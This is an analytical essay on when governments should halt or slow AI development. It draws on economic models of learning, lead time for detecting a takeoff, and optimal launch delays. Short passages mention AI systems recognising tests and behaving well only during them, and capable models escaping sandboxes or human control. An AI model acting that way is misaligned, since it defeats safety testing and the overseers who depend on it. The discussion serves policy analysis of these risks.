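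A government that is unsure of f should average the possible values of f in the runaway state, not the thresholds they imply, because the expected loss from waiting rises in proportion to f. Suppose it is 90 percent confident that a runaway could not cause a catastrophe before the perfect signal arrives, but thinks the chance would be 50 percent if that view is wrong. Its average f is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so it should halt when the probability of a runaway reaches 17 percent, even though the view it favours implies a threshold of 100 percent.

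## Where the evidence comes from

The first premise of the argument for waiting is that the evidence will become clearer. Even if that is true, it may favor a halt over continued development, depending on what produces the evidence. If evidence arrives with time, a government can halt development, still learn about the danger, and resume if the danger turns out not to be real. If it comes only from building stronger models, a halt also prevents the government from learning about the danger.

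In the break-even calculation, q was the chance that people learn the true state during a halt. It would be close to 1 if all learning came from waiting and close to 0 if it all came from doing. If governments can certainly lift the halt, lowering q from near 1 to near 0 raises the danger needed to justify halting from 4.5 to 90 percent per period.

Both kinds of learning apply to AI, but to different questions. METR estimated the acceleration at Anthropic from the benchmark scores of successive Claude models. A halt would end that series, so nobody could observe whether AI progress was still speeding itself up. Researchers could still study how existing models behave, for example whether they hide what they are doing, because a halt leaves those models in use. A halt would therefore cut off most of the evidence on whether a takeoff is under way, but only some of the evidence on whether one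 would be dangerous.

### Evidence that arrives with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns only by waiting. Each sector of its economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur at some point, in which the new technology turns out to have harmful uses that outweigh its benefits. Some sectors that have already switched then cannot switch back. The number of sectors using the technology affects how much damage a disaster does, but not whether or when it happens.

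Every year without a disaster is mildly good news. If μ is the probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the probability that a disaster will ever happen, μ, starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate λ of 5 percent a year, which means after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent.

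A sector should switch when its extra output this year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. In the example, this means when

Q₁ − Q₀ > μλη × [Q₀/(ρ − g₀) + (D − 1)Q₁/(ρ − g₁)].

Q₀ and Q₁ are the yearly outputs of the old and new technologies, g₀ and g₁ are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and D is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of the new technology's output. As μ falls, more sectors meet the condition, beginning with those where D is smallest. The best path is therefore gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, with a discount rate of 4 percent, a 50 percent chance that a sector cannot switch back, and values of D from 1 to 5.

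If the technology grows by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster, because the damage grows with the technology. A permanent harm that starts at 1 a year has a present value of 1/(ρ − g₁), which is about 71 at the lower growth rate and 500 at the higher one. The benefits of a safe technology also grow, but a short delay loses only a small part of them.

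These results are stronger evidence for slow deployment than for a halt. In the model, the new technology keeps improving at the same rate even if nobody uses it, so Acemoglu and Lensman don't consider what society would lose by stopping the improvement.

For Acemoglu and Lensman, a quiet year is reassuring only if a disaster could have come to light during it. A quiet year during a halt is therefore no evidence about models that nobody has built. They defend their assumption by noting that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before its use is widespread. That is plausible for disinformation or cyberattacks, but it is harder to see how people could discover in this way that some future system would escape human control. To learn about that danger while waiting, people would have to do research, and without it they might learn nothing from a halt.

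### Evidence from use and from testing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, kept the problem but changed the source of the evidence. His planner chooses how widely society uses AI in each of two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. If a fraction x of the possible users adopt a harmful AI in the first period, the planner discovers the harm with probability x before choosing again. If the planner discovers nothing, the probability of harm falls from μ to

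μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ].

If no one uses the technology, the probability stays at μ. The alternative is that evidence arrives with time alone, which Gans calls "lab learning". He argues that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend delay because they assume lab learning.

A numerical example shows how much the assumption matters. In it, b is 1, d is 4, and second-period results count at 90 percent of their value. For lab learning, the example assumes one period is enough to reveal any harm. The table gives the best level of use in the first period.

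| Probability of harm | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0 |
| 26% | 100% | 47% | 0 | 0 |
| 35% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The figures follow from Gans's payoffs. Two of the thresholds printed in his January 2024 manuscript do not.)

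Using AI for a single period produces an expected loss if the probability of harm is above 25 percent. At 35 percent, the loss is 0.4. The planner should still adopt AI fully at that probability if use reveals whether AI is harmful and people can reverse adoption, because there is a 65 percent chance of learning that AI is safe and gaining 1 in the next period. When nobody can reverse adoption, learning from use risks a larger loss, but at a 20 percent probability of harm the planner should still let 69 percent of users adopt AI. If lab research provides the evidence instead, the best level of adoption is zero, because the planner can learn the same thing without anyone using AI.

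Gans has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, which society can observe and then respond to. His argument doesn't carry over to a catastrophe that is itself the first clear sign of danger, because the planner would discover the harm too late to make a second choice.

Testing is a way to learn about a technology before the public uses it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) studied how to regulate AI algorithms whose effects on other people are very uncertain. They found that requiring tests or a regulator's approval was not enough to produce the best outcome for society, but mandatory testing came close when tests were cheap and developers were also liable for the harm they caused. In a May 2026 version, they propose a two-stage policy and find that it achieves the best outcome. The regulator first decides whether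 to release an algorithm at once or confine it to a *sandbox*, a restricted setting for experiments. The results of those experiments then determine whether the developer releases or withdraws it. Their March 2025 version gives beta testing and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as examples of such experiments.

Economists disagree about which kind of learning this is. Gans notes that beta testing requires no actual adoption, which makes it resemble lab learning, while Koh and Sanguanmoo list the work of Guerreiro and his co-authors under learning by doing. Both can be right because "doing" covers building a system as well as deploying it. A sandbox test needs an existing system but no public users. A ban on deployment would therefore leave this evidence available, while a halt to development would limit it to existing models.

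### Speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* allows for both kinds of learning at once. The two may also depend on each other. For example, a side effect may become visible only after people have used a powerful version of the technology for long enough.

In each period, a firm chooses a level of technology, which can never fall. The firm may know more than the regulator. It is also bolder than society, because it captures a larger share of the gains or bears a smaller share of the harm. The regulator does not know what the firm will learn or exactly what it wants.

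Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator works out how fast it would develop the technology if it were in control and had only its own information, then sets that pace as the firm's maximum. The limit changes as the regulator learns.

For example, suppose the technology can be at level 0, 1 or 2 in each of two years, and has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. The yearly payoffs to society are:

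| Level | Safe (80%) | Harmful (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +10 | −25 |
| 2 | +20 | −100 |

Going straight to level 2 has an expected value of −8 over the two years. Suppose the regulator can learn whether the technology is safe from a year at level 1, but not from a year at level 0. The regulator should then set the cap at 1 this year and raise it to 2 next year if the technology proves safe. The safe case contributes 24 to this plan's expected value, and the harmful case contributes −10 because the technology stays at level 1 for the second year, for a total of 14. If the regulator could also learn this from a year at level 0, the best cap this year would be 0, and the plan would be worth 16. So the same payoffs and the same 20 percent chance of harm can justify either a slow start or a temporary stop, depending on what people can learn at level 0.

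Suppose the firm counts only a tenth of the harm. Without a cap, it would go straight to level 2. With a cap of 1, a firm that knows no more than the regulator goes to level 1, and society gets the expected 14. If the firm secretly finds out before starting that the technology is harmful, it stays at level 0, and society's expected result rises to 24. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove a general *worst-case guarantee*: whatever the firm learns and however bold it is, society does at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly, and no other rule guarantees more. This is because a bold firm slows down only when it has learned something bad enough that society would want it to slow down too.

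The rule is also *time-consistent*, meaning that the regulator never has reason to switch later to a rule that does at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. Suppose the regulator had instead promised the firm level 2 next year in return for restraint this year. If the first year's evidence were discouraging but inconclusive, the firm might want to go ahead while the regulator would want to break its promise. A firm that foresaw this would have less reason to show restraint. When the number of technology levels is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that offers the worst-case guarantee.

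The guarantee assumes that a harmful technology also hurts the firm, though less than it hurts society, so it would not hold for a developer that profited from the harm. It is also limited to what the regulator could achieve with its own information. A regulator that sees mostly redacted reports might raise the cap too early or keep it low for years unnecessarily.

Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where today's limit should be, but they do comment on the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Writing in June 2026, they say that with hindsight the letter "seems premature", because stronger models had caused no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. The lack of harm is a weak reason, because a precaution can be right even if the danger never materialises, just as most halts under the cost–loss rule are unnecessary.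 What people learned is a better reason, since the letter's aim was to make people more confident about the effects of AI. But a six-month pause would mostly have delayed those lessons by about six months. People would have missed them only if the pause had lasted much longer than planned.

### Launching on test results

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more concrete model of testing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He supposes that a developer has built a system capable of *AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to do any intellectual work that people can do) but has not yet launched it. The initial risk that a launch would end in catastrophe is unknown, but it is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, so the average is 50 percent.

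Safety work then lowers the risk from any starting level. The developer retests the system each time the risk falls 20 percent below its level at the previous test. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 40 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails 40 percent of the time.

By the first test, an initial risk of 50 percent has fallen to 40 percent, and one of 99 percent to about 79 percent. The average risk has also fallen to 40 percent, so the system has a 60 percent chance of passing. Suppose that it passes. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each initial risk is its old probability, times the chance that such a system would pass, divided by the overall chance of a pass. For an initial risk of 20 percent, which is now 16 percent, this gives

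(1/7 × 0.84) / 0.6 = 20 percent,

up from 1/7, or about 14 percent. For an initial risk of 99 percent, it gives (1/7 × 0.208) / 0.6, or about 5 percent.

Safety work then lowers every risk by another fifth before the second test. The overall chance of failing is now about 19 percent. If the system fails, the same rule applies with the chance of failing in place of the chance of passing. An initial risk of 50 percent is now 32 percent, and it had a probability of 14.3 percent after the first test, so its new probability is

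(0.143 × 0.32) / 0.19 = 24 percent.

| Initial risk | Risk at first test | Probability before testing | After a pass | After a pass, then a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 14% | 24% | 1% |
| 5% | 4% | 14% | 23% | 4% |
| 20% | 16% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| 50% | 40% | 14% | 14% | 24% |
| 80% | 64% | 14% | 9% | 23% |
| 95% | 76% | 14% | 6% | 18% |
| 99% | 79% | 14% | 5% | 17% |

The average risk is about 24 percent after the pass and 43 percent after the later failure. A second pass would have lowered the risk to 13 percent. With no tests, the same safety work would have brought it to 32 percent.

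The solution to Bostrom's model is therefore a policy for deciding at each moment whether to launch or wait, based on the results so far, rather than a fixed launch date. Suppose that a developer will launch once the average risk is below 15 percent. Without tests, it has to wait until some time between the fifth and sixth falls of 20 percent. With tests, it has a 49 percent chance of passing both of the first two, and if it does, it can launch after only two falls. If the tests go badly, it waits longer. Bostrom solves the full problem numerically, with delays that depend on how he values the lives of people now alive. He finds that testing improves the expected outcome by only a small percentage, which he attributes partly to the tests being rare and insensitive.

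The tests are insensitive. A system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time, so a pass raises the odds in favour of the safer system by only an eighth. Six passes in a row would only about double them. Such tests can identify a terrible system but cannot show that a system is safe enough for a decision-maker with a 1 percent threshold. The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail more often. A system that recognised tests and behaved well during them would pass every time, so its passes would be worthless as evidence.

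### Pausing later, with stronger models to study

In Bostrom's model, the evidence comes from a finished system, which is an argument for pausing later instead of now. Researchers who want to know whether very capable models are dangerous can learn only a limited amount from weaker ones. Once stronger models exist, researchers can examine them directly, run them under restrictions, and look for the behaviour they fear. Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to pause before launching it widely.

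Others favour a *conditional pause*, which starts when a model shows a dangerous ability in agreed tests and ends when its developer can show that the danger is under control. Unlike a pause on a fixed date, a conditional pause depends on the evidence and starts when there is more to study.

A government can weigh this gain in learning against the added danger. In the earlier AI example, a halt that it can certainly lift is worth 85.5q. Suppose halting now would give a 20 percent chance of learning the state (q), while halting after one more generation of models would raise this to 80 percent. Halting now is worth about 17. Halting later is worth about 68, minus 100 times the chance that, in the runaway state, the extra generation causes a catastrophe. Halting later is therefore better if that chance is below about 51 percent. If the extra generation raises q only from 50 to 60 percent, the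 chance must be below about 9 percent. With a catastrophe ten times as bad, the limits are 5 percent and 0.9 percent.

The case for pausing later is good if the next models would teach people much more than today's and add little danger. But the most informative models may also be the most dangerous. A model too weak to escape human control gives little evidence about whether a stronger one would escape, and a model strong enough to settle the question may be able to escape itself. A sandbox reduces the danger of building such a model only if the model cannot get out. The trigger for a conditional pause therefore needs to be set well below the dangerous level of ability. A larger safety margin makes the pause safer but leaves researchers with weaker models to study.

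Surviving each new generation is a poor substitute for better tests. As with the quiet months considered earlier, if a runaway state has a 5 percent chance of producing catastrophe in each generation, ten generations without a catastrophe would lower the probability of that state only from 10 percent to about 6 percent.

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) analyse how this kind of evidence can mislead. In their model, a firm learns only by developing its technology, and the regulator does not know what the firm will learn. In the worst cases, each step without a disaster makes the firm slightly more optimistic, so that it stays just confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider such cases natural if the technology's harms would be sudden and extreme, like a pandemic. Under a simple tax on development, society's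 losses in these cases have no upper limit. As a remedy, they propose a hard limit on development that holds however optimistic the firm becomes and moves only when the regulator itself has learned more.

Learning by doing is much safer if dangerous models produce harmless warnings first. Suppose that in the runaway state each generation has a 50 percent chance of producing an unmistakable warning and a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophe, but never does both. The warning then comes first about 91 percent of the time. If warnings are as rare as catastrophes, a government that waits for a warning before halting has a 50 percent chance of suffering a catastrophe first.

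## Whether the evidence would arrive in time

A warning can come before the catastrophe and still be too late, because governments need time to believe it and act on it. The second premise of the argument for waiting is that they would have enough. *Lead time* is the time between evidence good enough to act on and the last moment at which a halt would still work. That moment comes before the end of the takeoff, since governments have to agree on a halt and enforce it. If the catastrophe comes at the end of the takeoff, then

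lead time = length of takeoff − (time to detect + confirm + decide + enforce).

If the result is negative, even perfect evidence arrives too late.

### How long a takeoff might last

Gan's scenario uses an 18-month takeoff, a figure from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). It is the time, at full speed, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group offered the figure "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed.

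The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) shows how wide the uncertainty is. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind it, gave a 30 percent chance that going from automated coding to superintelligence would take under a year, and a 60 percent chance that it would take under three. His forecast is not directly comparable to the 18-month figure, which has a less advanced endpoint. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) lowered the chance of very fast takeoffs, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits fully from better algorithms.

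These forecasts rest largely on judgment. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, wrote in December 2025 that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on when coding would be automated. He expected to see little evidence about takeoff speed in the following year.

### Eight months to see two doublings

METR tracks progress by *time horizon*, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon's doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR's older estimate was about seven months, and Kokotajlo used about four months for the recent trend.

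A government has to see at least two doublings to know whether progress is speeding up, because it has to compare the second with the first. If each doubling takes four months, this takes eight months, which is 44 percent of an 18-month takeoff and 89 percent of a 9-month one.

Two doublings may not be enough. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimates the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about 4.9 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The top of the interval is almost two doublings above the bottom. The models attempt many of the same tasks, so some of the error is probably common to all of them, and METR may know the trend more precisely than it knows any single value.

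In a real takeoff, the doublings would get shorter, so the evidence would come sooner. If the second doubling took 70 percent as long as the first, the government would see both in 6.8 months instead of 8. But shorter doublings would also bring the end of the takeoff sooner.

The government must then decide and act. *The scramble*, one writer's rough sketch of an emergency deal between the United States and China, allows two to four weeks for a first agreement. Suppose that deciding takes one month and enforcement two, so that a halt takes effect 11 months after the takeoff begins:

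| Length of takeoff | Share gone after eight months | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 89% | −2 months |
| 12 months | 67% | 1 month |
| 18 months | 44% | 7 months |
| 36 months | 22% | 25 months |

Lifland forecasts a 30 percent chance of a takeoff with a lead time of a month at best. If the evidence came too late 30 percent of the time in the runaway state, waiting would be worthwhile only when the probability of a runaway was below about 3 percent, using the earlier costs of 10 for a halt and 1,000 for a catastrophe.

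The table is based on the assumption that nobody learns anything before the takeoff starts. Signs of automation may appear earlier, which would lengthen the lead time. But the AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that AI has automated coding, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones.

METR's measurements may also fail when governments need them most. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the newest models it has measured have reached that range. Longer tasks are expensive to build and time because someone has to pay human experts to do them. According to Metavert, METR's page listed no updates between 8 May and 6 October 2026. A gap that long would cover more than half of a 9-month takeoff. Kokotajlo worried that METR would largely give up measuring horizons by 2027, leaving people unable to tell steady growth from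 an explosion.

### Why the current readings disagree

Other measurements seem to conflict. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, although Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Yet in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, reports a similar split. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August.

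All of these can be correct. Suppose that research consists of tasks done one after another, and that Claude does 26 percent of the work instantly while people do the rest at their usual speed. The research then takes 74 percent as long, so it goes about 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half the work to double the speed. A large increase in AI's share of the work can therefore speed up research modestly, especially if experiments still have to wait for chips.

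A third quantity is the strength of the feedback loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked when AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their rough figures, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. Because ideas become harder to find, research effort has to double for the next doubling of efficiency to come as quickly as the last. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain roughly doubles research productivity, which works out to about 15 percent per point.

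Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to only 9 percent per point. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

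However, the 9 percent is an average. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain would be about 19 percent per point, and the loop would already be above the threshold. The productivity data are too poor to rule this out. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* cites a METR study that found developers were only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought that result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several agents at once, so the time they spend on one task no longer shows how much they get done.

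*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes AI self-improvement with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and when it is below 1, the effect dies away. A system can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, so the crossing might go unnoticed. Progress can also be fast for other reasons while the number is below 1.

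For example, suppose that the first cycle produces an improvement of size 1 and each later improvement is 1.1 times the last. Two cycles after the first, the total is 3.31. If each improvement is instead 0.9 times the last, the total is 2.71. The difference is 22 percent, which would be hard to detect with an estimate as uncertain as METR's for Anthropic. Ten cycles after the first, the totals are 18.5 and 6.9, and the difference would be easy to detect. If a cycle lasts three months, two cycles take six months and ten take two and a half years.

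Faster progress may also have a temporary cause. Companies began to spend much more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) around 2024, and *METR time horizons* (2026) predicts that the pace will fall back once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of their computing. Kokotajlo also leaned towards this explanation in 2025 but thought it plausible that the faster trend was an early sign of an explosion.

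Forecasters who accept the same past data can reach very different conclusions. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the AI Futures Model's assumption about whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last could move its forecast date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

### Late evidence and later danger

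The lead-time formula treats the catastrophe as a single event at the end of the takeoff. The danger could instead build up along the way, and Gan's scenario gives a reason for some optimism about late evidence. Three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the capability gain, which doesn't begin until month 15.1 of 18. Gan's equations imply the following path at full speed:

| Month | Share of capability gain completed | Speed of progress, relative to the start | Chance that catastrophe has already happened |
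|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 2.2 times | 6% |
| 11 | 25% | 3.4 times | 12% |
| 15 | 49% | 7.4 times | 29% |
| 18 | 100% | 28 times | 75% |

A government that detected the takeoff by month 8 and had a halt in force by month 11 would have run a 12 percent risk, but most of the danger would still be ahead. Existing models would remain a danger during the halt. A government that took until month 15 would have run a 29 percent risk, and three more months would raise it to 75 percent.

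These numbers are judgments, and Gan assumed rather than derived the concentration of hazard in the second half. If the hazard were spread evenly over the capability gain, the risk by month 11 would be 29 percent instead of 12, still well below 75 percent. Late evidence is useful in this scenario mainly because capability grows slowly at first.

But a slow start also makes the evidence harder to interpret. By month 8, progress would be only 2.2 times as fast as at the beginning. METR's estimate for Anthropic was similar, at 1.9, and informed people still disagree about what it means. A government might not be convinced until progress was seven times as fast as at the beginning, which in Gan's scenario would happen at about month 15. If deciding on a halt and enforcing it then took three months, the halt would come at the end of the takeoff.

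The optimistic result also depends on the takeoff lasting 18 months. If the same path took nine months, the chance of catastrophe by month 8 would be about 38 percent, and the takeoff would be over before a halt could take effect in month 11.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about a hundred experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the *evidence dilemma*. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, they may be unprepared, or it may be too late to prevent the harm.

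In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued that holding AI regulation to a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries had used similar calls for evidence to delay regulation. They thought regulation should first aim to produce evidence, by helping people identify and study the risks. Their criticism is especially strong for a takeoff, because the companies that would bear the cost of a halt also hold most of the evidence that could justify one.

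The case for demanding more evidence is that governments can easily protect against the wrong thing. A government that halted because of a forecast of automated coding in 2028 might be two decades early if the forecast depended on one doubtful assumption. Rinehart's preference for detection over prevention fits this view. IFP thinks some preparation is justified now, but warns that hurried responses to public alarm, such as broad bans on data centres, could be badly designed. It favours measures that would be useful even if the dangers turned out not to be real.

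The two sides are closer on collecting evidence than on halting. IFP wants companies to share information about how far they have automated their research, which is the kind of evidence-seeking policy that Casper and his co-authors support. Cunningham and colleagues list what would help most:

- how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies
- how companies divide their research spending between people, data, chips for experiments and the running of AI models
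- what share of technical advances comes from AI

Such reports would cost far less than a halt and could lengthen the lead time. If they let a government confirm a takeoff in four months instead of eight, the lead time in a nine-month takeoff would rise from −2 months to 2 months.

Governments could also save time by agreeing in advance on what would trigger action. IFP proposes identifying the kinds of automated research most likely to be dangerous and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety research or useful applications. People who disagree about whether a takeoff is likely could still agree on a threshold, since those who think it unlikely would not expect a company to reach it.

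The threshold, like the trigger for a conditional pause, would need a safety margin. *AI breakout time* adds that a higher threshold leaves less time after a company crosses it, because each step towards dangerous capability makes the next one faster.

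## Using a halt to reduce the danger

A halt that starts in time also gives researchers a chance to make AI safer, which is the main reason many people want a pause. According to Gan, Dario Amodei argues that slowing down could give researchers a year or two to work on alignment, testing and interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model).

This benefit is not quasi-option value, because it exists even if nobody learns which state the world is in. In the AI example, the runaway state has a probability of 10 percent, a catastrophe costs 1,000, and success is worth 95 after a delay. Suppose that a government can lift a halt freely, and that safety work during the halt turns half of all runaway cases into benign ones without revealing which case is real. The probability of the runaway state is then 5 percent, and resuming development is worth

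0.95 × 95 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 40.25.

The halt could also reveal the state, with or without making AI safer:

| What the halt achieves | Value of halting | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Makes AI safer | 40.25 | 0 |
| Reveals the state | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Both | 90.25 | 50 |

The benefits of safety work and of learning the state overlap. If people will learn the state anyway, safety work adds less than 5, because they would never have resumed development in the runaway state. If safety work has already halved the danger, learning the state adds only 50. Counting 40.25 for safety and 85.5 for information as separate benefits would overstate the value of a pause by about 35.

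If a halt would teach people little about takeoff, the case for halting to gain information is weak, but the case for halting to do safety work may still be strong. Someone who is certain that today's methods would end in catastrophe has nothing to learn about the state, but would gain 40.25 if safety work cut the probability of catastrophe to 5 percent. In practice the same research often serves both purposes, as in Bostrom's testing model, where safety work lowers the risk and leads to new tests.

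### How long to delay a launch

Bostrom counts the lives lost while developers spend time on safety. In his simplest timing model, a developer can launch superintelligence at any time, and the best date is the one that gives people now alive the longest life expectancy. Before the launch, they die at a rate m₀ of 2.5 percent a year, which leaves them 40 more years on average. A failed launch kills everyone at once. After a successful launch, better medicine cuts the death rate to m₁, about 0.07 percent a year, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in developed countries today, which gives people another 1,400 years on average.

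The chance of failure is p₀ at first, and safety work lowers it at a steady rate r, so that after t years it is p₀e⁻ʳᵗ. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. Put another way, the developer should launch when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, r is about 0.105 and p* is about 19 percent. At that level, another year of safety work would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But the delay would give each person about a 2 percent chance of dying before a launch that would have saved them, so the two effects cancel out.

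The table applies the formula to other rates of progress:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 0 | 0 | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | 0 | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

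Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour an early launch. If safety work removes 90 percent of the risk each year, most of the danger is gone within two years and a longer delay gains little. If it removes only 1 percent a year, the deaths from other causes during a delay outweigh the gain in safety. Intermediate rates favour the longest delays, because progress is slow enough to take years but fast enough to justify the deaths in the meantime.

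Launching at once can come out best in this model, even with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, because the model counts only the life expectancy of people now alive. In an online discussion of the paper, readers objected that living people also care whether humanity continues. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this narrow view all things considered, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view.

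The best time to launch depends heavily on which background danger is counted. In 2021 Damon Binder proposed a simpler rule that counts the extinction of humanity instead of the deaths of individuals. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. Suppose the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent a year and safety work removes 10 percent of the AI risk each year. Binder's rule then justifies a launch only when the AI risk has fallen to about 0.9 percent, compared with 19 percent in the table. Starting from 50 percent, this takes about 38 years instead of nine.

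Discounting the future also affects the length of the delay. If people value each year of life 3 percent less than the year before, the nine-year delay becomes about 11 years, because the centuries of life after a successful launch count for less. But if life after the launch would also be far better than life today, discounting can shorten the delay, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

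### A short pause after AGI arrives

Because nobody can launch AGI yet and safety research may not progress at a steady rate, Bostrom divides the time before a launch into two phases. Safety research progresses moderately in the first phase, which ends when a system capable of AGI exists. In the second, he expects researchers to make a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", because they can study that system and use it for research. He assumes the burst lasts weeks or months and is followed by about a year of fast progress, several years of slower progress, and then a long period with very little.

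This pattern explains why a short pause is so often best. Suppose safety work removes risk at a yearly rate of 90 percent for the first three months after AGI becomes available, 50 percent for the next year, and 10 percent after that. If the risk is 20 percent when AGI arrives, it falls to 11 percent after three months and to below 6 percent after another year. Progress at 10 percent a year justifies further delay only while the risk is above 19 percent, so the developer should launch after 15 months. The best pause is three months if the risk starts at 5 percent, still 15 months if it starts at 50 percent, and about three years if it starts at 80 percent.

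In Bostrom's scenarios that include discounting and some aversion to risk, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. He also finds that a developer who can choose the length of both phases should often shorten the first. The same number of lives are lost during a month of delay whenever it comes, but the amount of risk removed in that month depends on the pace of research. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk per year, a month of it removes less than 1 percent. If it removes 90 percent per year, a month removes about 17 percent.

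The argument for hurrying towards AGI therefore depends on the windfall, whose size is a guess. A developer who hurried and found no windfall would have given up safety work for nothing. The model also includes no chance of catastrophe before launch, so a company in the model can build AGI and study it safely for as long as it likes before launching it.

### The value of a month

In Gan's model, the danger builds up throughout the takeoff rather than coming from a single launch, and it has two sources. *State hazard* comes from models that already exist and grows with every month they remain in use. *Step hazard* comes from building a stronger model with unknown properties and grows with every unit of capability gained. A pause stops step hazard but not state hazard. A slowdown leaves total step hazard unchanged, because the company still takes the same steps, but it increases state hazard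 because those steps take more months.

Research builds up a stock of safety knowledge, S, that makes every later model less dangerous. If F is the level of capability and f is the amount gained per month, the hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × f] × e⁻ˢ,

where h is the state hazard and k is the step hazard, both before any protection. Raising S by 0.69 halves the hazard. Adding up λ over the months of the takeoff gives a cumulative hazard H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. The 75 percent chance in the full-speed scenario corresponds to an H of 1.386.

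To find out whether a month's pause is worthwhile, Gan compares the protection it adds with the danger of standing still. The net saving in cumulative hazard is approximately

mA − w.

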